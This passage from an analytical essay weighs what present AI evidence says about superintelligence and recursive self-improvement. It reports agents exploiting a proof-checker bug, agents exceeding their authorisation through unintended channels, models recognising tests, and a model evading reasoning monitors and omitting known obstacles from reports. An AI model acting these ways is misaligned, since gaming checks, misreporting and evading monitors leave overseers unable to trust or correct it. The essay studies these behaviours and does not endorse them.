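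In the medical example, if 50% of patients are known to recover without the drug, a trial needs about 27,000 patients to keep the risk of error at 5% in either direction. Even a superintelligence couldn't extract information that the results don't contain, though it might find a better experiment. It would also have to wait for the results of clinical trials.

Genewein and colleagues warn that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a specific task, such as curing ageing. Many of the bounds apply to exact solutions or worst cases, while good approximations often take much less computation. A useful negative result would have to show that even a good approximation is infeasible, and far fewer such proofs exist. For many problems, researchers may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding one and running it. Theory therefore rules out an all-knowing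 machine but not one that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

Some advantages of a superintelligence are easier to predict because existing AI systems have them. Anyone with the hardware can copy a trained model exactly, run many copies at once and give them all the same new information. A superintelligence that runs on digital computers would have these advantages whatever its goals.

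How much else we can infer about a superintelligence from present systems depends on how it is built. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could be combined: larger versions of current systems, new algorithms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Present trends are most informative about the first. A new algorithm could break those trends, and a group can behave differently from its members. Millions of human-level systems working together could be superintelligent, so testing one copy at a time could miss the abilities that matter most.

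### Whether errors become more systematic

A finding about present models is more likely to apply to a superintelligence if developers train the superintelligence with the same method, the finding holds across several model sizes, and researchers understand the mechanism behind it. Understanding the mechanism matters because a trend can reverse beyond the measured range.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the systematic part, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, and *variance* is the inconsistent part:

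error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

Errors became less systematic the longer the models reasoned or acted. The extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same science question, those with longer reasoning also had less systematic errors, although they were about as accurate. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (weights), their errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

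Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a harmful goal. But inconsistent errors can make up a larger share of all errors without becoming more common, as these invented numbers show.

| System | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
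| Large model | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Large model, average of ten attempts | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 9% |

The large model is more incoherent than the small one but makes fewer errors of both kinds. In the last row, the system averages ten independent attempts, which divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini. A superintelligence that checked its work against many attempts could therefore fail rarely but systematically. Averaging is harder for actions in the world, because a system often can't undo one attempt before it makes another.

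The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting errors could dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink. They didn't investigate why incoherence rises, so it is unknown whether it would keep rising in a much more capable system.

### Whether models know they are being tested

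Tests of behaviour are less informative if a model can tell them apart from ordinary use. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no harmful behaviour. If the model can't recognise tests, the evaluators can be about 95% confident that it behaves harmfully less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If it recognises 900 of the tests and behaves well in them because they are tests, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it does this in all 1,000, the results set no limit.

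It is unclear whether this *evaluation awareness* grows steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that it does. But the paper excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no simple trend with model size in the scores of *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a prompt is a test. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best probe's score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion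 to 0.59 at 27 billion.

These results are evidence against a universal law, but they don't show that larger models are less able to recognise tests. A larger model may store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read. A probe can also find information that the model never uses to decide how to behave. Neither study used models close to the current frontier in size or training, so extending either result to a superintelligence would be guesswork.

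### Loopholes and unauthorised actions

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what the developer intended. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants, but instead put a bucket over its head so it could no longer see any. Much more capable models do something similar when they cheat in METR's time-horizon tests.

Researchers partly understand why agents exploit loopholes in their scoring. A program that scores an agent's work covers the behaviour its designers anticipated, but an agent that searches widely may find behaviour they didn't anticipate. More searching makes this more likely even if the agent's goals stay the same. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a loophole, ten attempts have about a 1% chance. A thousand agents making ten attempts each are almost certain to find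 it, and an agent that does can tell the others.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in a human.

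In 2026, groups of agents also went beyond what their developers had authorised during real evaluations, sometimes through communication channels that nobody had meant to give them. Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are unlikely to be isolated bugs, because complex evaluations leave many gaps. But a list of incidents doesn't show whether the behaviour is becoming more common across models. If companies run ten times as many agents and see five times as many incidents, the rate per agent has halved. Measuring a trend would require giving successive models the same opportunities to exceed their authority.

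The tendency of AI systems to exploit loopholes in their scoring is among the findings most likely to apply to a superintelligence, because it depends on imperfect scoring and extensive search rather than the details of today's models. A stronger system trained against a flawed score should therefore find more of the flaws. This doesn't imply that the system will want power for its own sake, or that it will exploit flaws after training if developers have taught it not to.

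### What chess and Go programs show

Game programs show that human ability is not a natural limit and how much a system can gain from additional computation. In the Elo rating system used for Go, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero reports a rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its neural network without any search through future moves. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

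Such gains usually require multiplying the computing power. If every doubling adds 50 points, a thousandfold increase adds about 500, enough to score roughly 95% against the original program. The next 500 points would require another thousandfold increase. Genewein and colleagues stress that brute force alone doesn't work even in chess. Programs became superhuman because they learned which moves were worth examining and so didn't have to search most of the possibilities.

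These returns may not carry over to research. A Go program can simulate the result of a move exactly and with very little computation, but a system that designs drugs can't simulate a patient that well. The games support the claim that machines can far exceed people, but they don't show how much computing power that would take in other fields.

Superhuman game-playing programs can also have serious blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by luring it into blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

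The weakness persisted when the researchers trained KataGo against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*. The new program also reached superhuman strength, but newly trained attackers beat every defence.

The likely cause is that KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it rarely met the strange positions that the attackers create. A system's average score measures its performance in the situations it usually meets, but an opponent can search for the ones it handles worst. A superintelligence that learned in a similar way could have similar weaknesses. However, the attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and KataGo couldn't stop mid-game to work out why it was losing. A more general system might notice the pattern of attack or refuse to play. It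 is therefore unsafe to assume that a superintelligence would be flawless or that people would find its flaws in time to control it.

### Whether training determines what a system wants

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known argument that a superintelligence would not have the goals its developers intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the fact that developers don't write a model's goals. Training favours outputs that score well, and many different goals could produce the same outputs. Those goals would lead to different actions once the system had options it never had in training. A superintelligence would have many such options, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the goals it might have would lead to a world without people.

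They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that provide the taste without the energy. New technology let people satisfy their evolved tastes without getting the benefit that had led selection to favour those tastes.

There are small examples of this in AI. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. During training, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests had led to much the same behaviour, so the developers couldn't tell which one the agent had learned.

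Thorstad replies that such examples often come from very simple systems, and that broader training leaves less room for mistakes of this kind. A language model learns from text on nearly every area of human knowledge, and so learns what people would consider a terrible way to carry out an instruction. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. On this view, how models generalise from their training is evidence about how later models will behave.

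A model's statement that it would refuse to cause harm is weak evidence by itself, because a system with harmful goals that understood what people wanted to hear would say the same. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a system can know what people value without sharing those values. Models' behavior over long tasks in which they could gain from misbehaving is better evidence.

But the critics are right that it isn't enough to point out how many goals would fit the training data. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, yet people often predict the eleventh correctly because some curves are much more plausible than others. Training also favours some goals over others, and a network that learns from human writing may acquire humanlike goals more easily than alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore has the same weakness that Thorstad found in the power-seeking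 theorems. They need a reason to think that training favours harmful goals, or at least doesn't strongly favour safe ones.

Predictions from a curve are also less reliable far outside the data. As Thorstad says, broader training brings more situations within the range of the data, but developers can't safely include the most important one, where a system really could overpower everyone who might correct it. They can simulate that situation, but a capable system might recognise the simulation.

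Today's good behaviour is therefore less reassuring if systems can tell when they are being tested. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to have safe or harmful goals, and that a system with safe goals would pass a set of tests 95% of the time. If a system with harmful goals would usually reveal them and pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of safe goals from 50% to 83%. If it would recognise most of the tests and pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 54%.

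Even the stronger result would directly concern only the system tested. It would be better evidence about a larger model trained in the same way than about one built around a new learning method, because a different method could lead to different goals.

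## Which observations would narrow the range of claims

Most results that AI companies announce fit both the fast and the slow view of AI progress. The table lists seven observations for which the two views predict different results. They follow the order of the disputed links between present systems and superintelligence. People on each side have rarely stated their predictions in this form, so most entries are inferences from their arguments.

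| Disputed link | Observation | Prediction if the link holds | Prediction if it fails | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results carry over to real work | 80% time horizon on real research tasks | Doubles about every five months | Doubles every year and a half or so | OpenAI, but its mix of tasks changes |
| Skill extends to judgment tasks | Research plans that experts score without knowing who wrote them | Match good researchers' plans in 2027 | Stay clearly worse | METR and Epoch AI have small tests with human judges |
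| AI automates AI research | Main stages of training that AI completes alone | Appear in 2027 and spread | People still have to connect the tasks | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
| Feedback speeds up the whole field | Pace of progress at several developers | At least doubles and stays there | Doubles at one company or only briefly | Epoch AI for public models, companies for internal ones |
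| Feedback sustains itself | Capability gains at fixed training compute | Come faster and faster | Keep a steady pace or slow down | Companies, mostly in private |
| Feedback sustains itself | Research output per unit of AI labour | Holds up as AI labour multiplies | Falls steeply | OpenAI publishes the labour, but only rough measures of output |
| Present traits carry over to a superintelligence | Rate of a behaviour, such as reward hacking, in models of different sizes | Persists as models grow | Vanishes or changes direction | Researchers, mostly on smaller models |

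### Real tasks, judgment and autonomy

The first row could be informative within a year. A rough fit to OpenAI's figures puts its agents' 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 17 minutes in October 2026. If that horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be about 26 minutes in October 2027. If it starts doubling every five months, as the 50% horizon has, it will be about an hour and a half. OpenAI could remove the main doubt about its data by saving a few hundred real requests, with the code as it stood at the time, and giving every new model the same requests.

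For judgment tasks, the experts should not know which work came from AI. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, though one of them was not at all sure this would last. Some call the agents' output "AI slop", Infobae reports. Judges with that opinion might mark down a good plan if they knew an agent had written it. A blind test also needs about 200 comparisons to have a reasonable chance of distinguishing a system whose plans win 60% of the time from one whose plans win half the time. Comparing the results of the experiments that people and AI propose would be better still, but slower and much more expensive.

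Anthropic's index of research automation is relevant to the third row. It rates tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work by August, but that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

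A rise in the AL4 share from 26% to 60% would be less informative than it seems, because Narayanan also expects AI to become able to do nearly all research tasks. He disagrees with forecasts of short timelines about what happens when people stop connecting those tasks. A company could test this by giving AI sole charge of one stage of training, such as preparing pretraining data, while a human team with AI assistants does the same job. If the AI's version were as good across several trials, it would be hard to argue that people are the bottleneck in that stage.

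### Whether the feedback sustains itself

METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only Anthropic. Catching up with competitors or tuning models for an internal index could explain a speed-up at one company, but they are poor explanations for the same speed-up at three. OpenAI's much smaller increase is therefore some of the more useful evidence so far against a general acceleration. If OpenAI and Google also doubled their pace and kept it up for a year, people who expect slow progress would have to find a cause that all three companies share, such as faster growth in computing power.

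Measuring efficiency gains at fixed training compute would help narrow the range of claims. A company could train a mid-sized model every few months with the same amount of compute but its newest methods. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles about every 7.6 months. Research 1.7 times as fast would cut this to about 4.5 months. If the feedback from AI to AI research sustained itself, later doublings would take even less time, even if staff and compute for experiments grew no faster. If doublings kept taking about 4.5 months, AI would be a very useful research tool but not the start of an intelligence explosion.

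A large natural experiment will soon provide evidence on the sixth row. From May to October, the AI labour that each OpenAI researcher used rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per day, where an agent workday is eight hours of continuous work. If an agent workday is worth as much as a researcher's own, and each researcher supplies one per day, total labour per researcher rose from 1.5 to 6.7 workdays per day, or to about 4.5 times its earlier level. With research compute unchanged, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress should become about 2.3 times as fast. If an agent workday is worth only a tenth of a researcher's, it should become 1.25 times as fast.

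OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, not much faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole industry. Most of that period came before the increase in agent labour, and research done in October may not improve a finished model until the following spring, so the slow pace doesn't yet show that the extra labour was wasted. By late 2027, the labour will have had time to affect finished models. If the index is still rising by about 16 points a year then, that would be strong evidence that agent workdays contribute little to progress, unless some other input had become scarcer.

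The last row concerns what a superintelligence would be like rather than when it will arrive. The most useful studies would vary only model size and give every model the same opportunity to misbehave. Comparisons of successive commercial models provide weaker evidence because developers change the data, training and safeguards between releases.

### An example with three views

The effect of an observation depends on which views it distinguishes. Suppose someone starts with a 25% chance that AI progress will become self-sustaining before 2030, 50% that AI will speed up research but the speed-up will level off, and 25% that people will remain the bottleneck and the present speed-up will fade.

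The first observation is that at least two developers sustain twice their earlier pace for a full year, and outside evaluators confirm it. Suppose this has a 70% chance on the first view, 30% on the second and 5% on the third. The second observation is that each doubling of efficiency at fixed training compute then takes less time than the last, after allowing for growth in staff and research compute. If the first observation has already occurred, suppose the second observation has a 60% chance on the first view, 15% on the second view and 5% on the third.

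| View | At the start | After the first observation | After both | If the first doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 25% | 52% | 82% | 11% |
| A speed-up that levels off | 50% | 44% | 18% | 53% |
| People remain the bottleneck | 25% | 4% | Under 1% | 36% |

The first observation nearly eliminates the slowest view, because it is 14 times as likely under self-sustaining acceleration. Its likelihood ratio between the two faster views is only 2.3 to 1, so it doesn't settle whether there will be an explosion. The second observation distinguishes those two views better, with a ratio of 4 to 1.

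These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how good the measurement is. If the companies' indexes were so easy to inflate that the first observation had a 30% chance of occurring even if the slowest view were true, that view would have a probability of 19% after it instead of 4%. Checking the measurement can change an estimate about as much as collecting more of the same data.

### Popular observations that settle little

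**Another saturated benchmark.** In the same example, suppose a new benchmark reaches its maximum score. The chance of this was 98% on the first view, 95% on the second and 90% on the third, so the probability of self-sustaining acceleration rises from 25% to 26%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that used OpenAI's features, and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to around this model. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmark's organisers do not consider saturation proof of AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

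**Lines of code and other activity.** At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The company evidently thinks agents are worth the money, but it would also spend heavily if it only hoped they would become worth it. The number of experiments is somewhat better evidence than the amount of code or spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and were correlated with the use of Codex. However, available compute had also grown substantially, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate. Some of the additional experiments may also have been bad ones.

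A single alarming incident shows that a behaviour is possible, and it may justify a new safeguard, but it doesn't show a trend. AI agents make so many decisions that even very rare behaviour will occur. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August. Business Today reports that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 that month.

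A missed date is real but limited evidence against a forecast. Someone whose median date for superintelligence is the end of 2027 sees a 50% chance that it won't have arrived by then. Suppose a reader gives this forecast the same weight as a rival one that puts the chance of arrival by then at only 10%. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the reader should give the first forecast 36% of the weight and the second 64%. The reasons for the miss may be more informative, for example if AI had automated most research tasks and progress still hadn't sped up.

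### The thresholds developers have set

Anthropic and OpenAI have both defined in writing, in advance, the levels of AI self-improvement at which they promise stronger precautions, though each company decides for itself whether it has reached them.

Anthropic's threshold is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered February to July, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point, and it still rated the risk from automated research as "low". A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before, because the company's best task-based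 tests had saturated.

METR had reviewed an earlier version of this argument in Anthropic's February report and found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later reported finding such acceleration at the company. The review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. In its review of the August report, METR thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

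Ajeya Cotra went further after reading METR's November assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz). Whether she is right depends partly on whether all acceleration counts or only AI's contribution. METR's central estimate of the whole acceleration is 1.9x, just under 2x. If only AI's contribution counts and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total would have to reach about 2.4x (2^1.25 ≈ 2.38) for AI's contribution to reach 2x. The choice of baseline also matters, because the current pace is a larger multiple of a slower past pace.

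No available measurement is precise enough to show exactly when 2x is crossed. The lower end of METR's confidence interval is about 21% below its central estimate. With an interval that wide, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5x before the whole interval was above 2x. A company that waits for statistical proof will therefore act late, while one that acts when the interval first includes 2x may take precautions before it needs them. Acting early usually does less harm than acting late, at least for precautions such as better security.

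Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on the tests for the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement capability. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets this threshold. Its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. The two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so among these categories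 they differ only in self-improvement.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This definition closely matches OpenAI's survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An internal safety group advises on these ratings, and OpenAI's leadership decides them.

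A High rating does little to distinguish the fast view from the slow one, since AI would be a good assistant by now under either. A Critical rating would distinguish them much better, because it requires roughly a fivefold speedup, and even the top of METR's range for Anthropic is only 3x. Anthropic's threshold is between the two, which makes it more useful as a warning but also more open to dispute.

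### Why the evidence is hard to get

The most capable models are often unreleased, including three that METR used to estimate Anthropic's pace. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies can run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can. A test of a public model with an ordinary amount of computing power may therefore miss much of what its developer can do with it.

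Models can also distort the results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. These omissions could affect OpenAI's measurements of its own research. If an agent doesn't mention that it skipped a failing step, the AI classifier that judges the session may count the task as a success.

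Human comparisons become slow and expensive as tasks get longer. METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* starts by timing skilled people. If five people each spend 160 hours on a month-long task at $100 an hour, that task costs $80,000, and a set of 50 costs $4 million. For year-long tasks, the delay would be a bigger problem than the cost, because models' time horizons would grow about tenfold before the first person finished if they doubled every 3.6 months. Evaluators can avoid some of the delay and cost by using projects that people have already completed, as METR did with the NanoGPT speedrun, but then the solutions may be in the models' training data.

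Companies could remove redaction more quickly than any other obstacle. It hampers people who suspect METR's estimate is too low as much as those who suspect it is too high.

### What companies could publish, and who could check it

Two economists at METR, who helped write the paper with the wish list, consider the recent documents on Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 helpful but say companies could release many more useful facts. These figures, for each quarter, would help show how strongly better models speed up algorithmic progress:

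- the number of research staff and the amount of agent labour they use
- compute for experiments, separately from compute for final training runs
- gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- benchmark scores of internal models, with the dates when training finished

METR saw data on most of these at Anthropic. A company could publish each one as an index that starts at 100 in October 2025. This would show how fast each one grew without revealing how many chips the company has or what methods it uses.

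OpenAI argues that AI developers should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Its November post covers the inputs to research, the research process and the resulting gains in capability. Anthropic has suggested that other companies regularly publish measurements comparable to its automation index, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Unless companies agree on what counts as a "task" and as "leading" one, one could report 30% and another 60% when both are at the same stage.

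Voluntary reports also let the company choose which evidence to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for publishing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to, but on the condition that it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

McCandlish argues that publication would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a weaker reason to withhold indexes like these than to withhold research methods, though even growth rates could help competitors, for example by showing that extra compute for experiments had been worthwhile. He calls the redactions a trade-off and says the company is still assessing it.

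Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including the full report. This would partly answer McCandlish's objection, because legislators could read the evidence without publishing it. They would need technical advisers they trusted, and other researchers still couldn't check the analysis.

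McCandlish thinks the assessment shows the value of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company on a continuing basis, which Anthropic has committed to having. They could track the pace of research from quarter to quarter, which isn't possible in one 11-week visit. If a second team with the same access made its own estimate before seeing METR's, comparing the two would show how much the 2x figure depends on who interprets the data.
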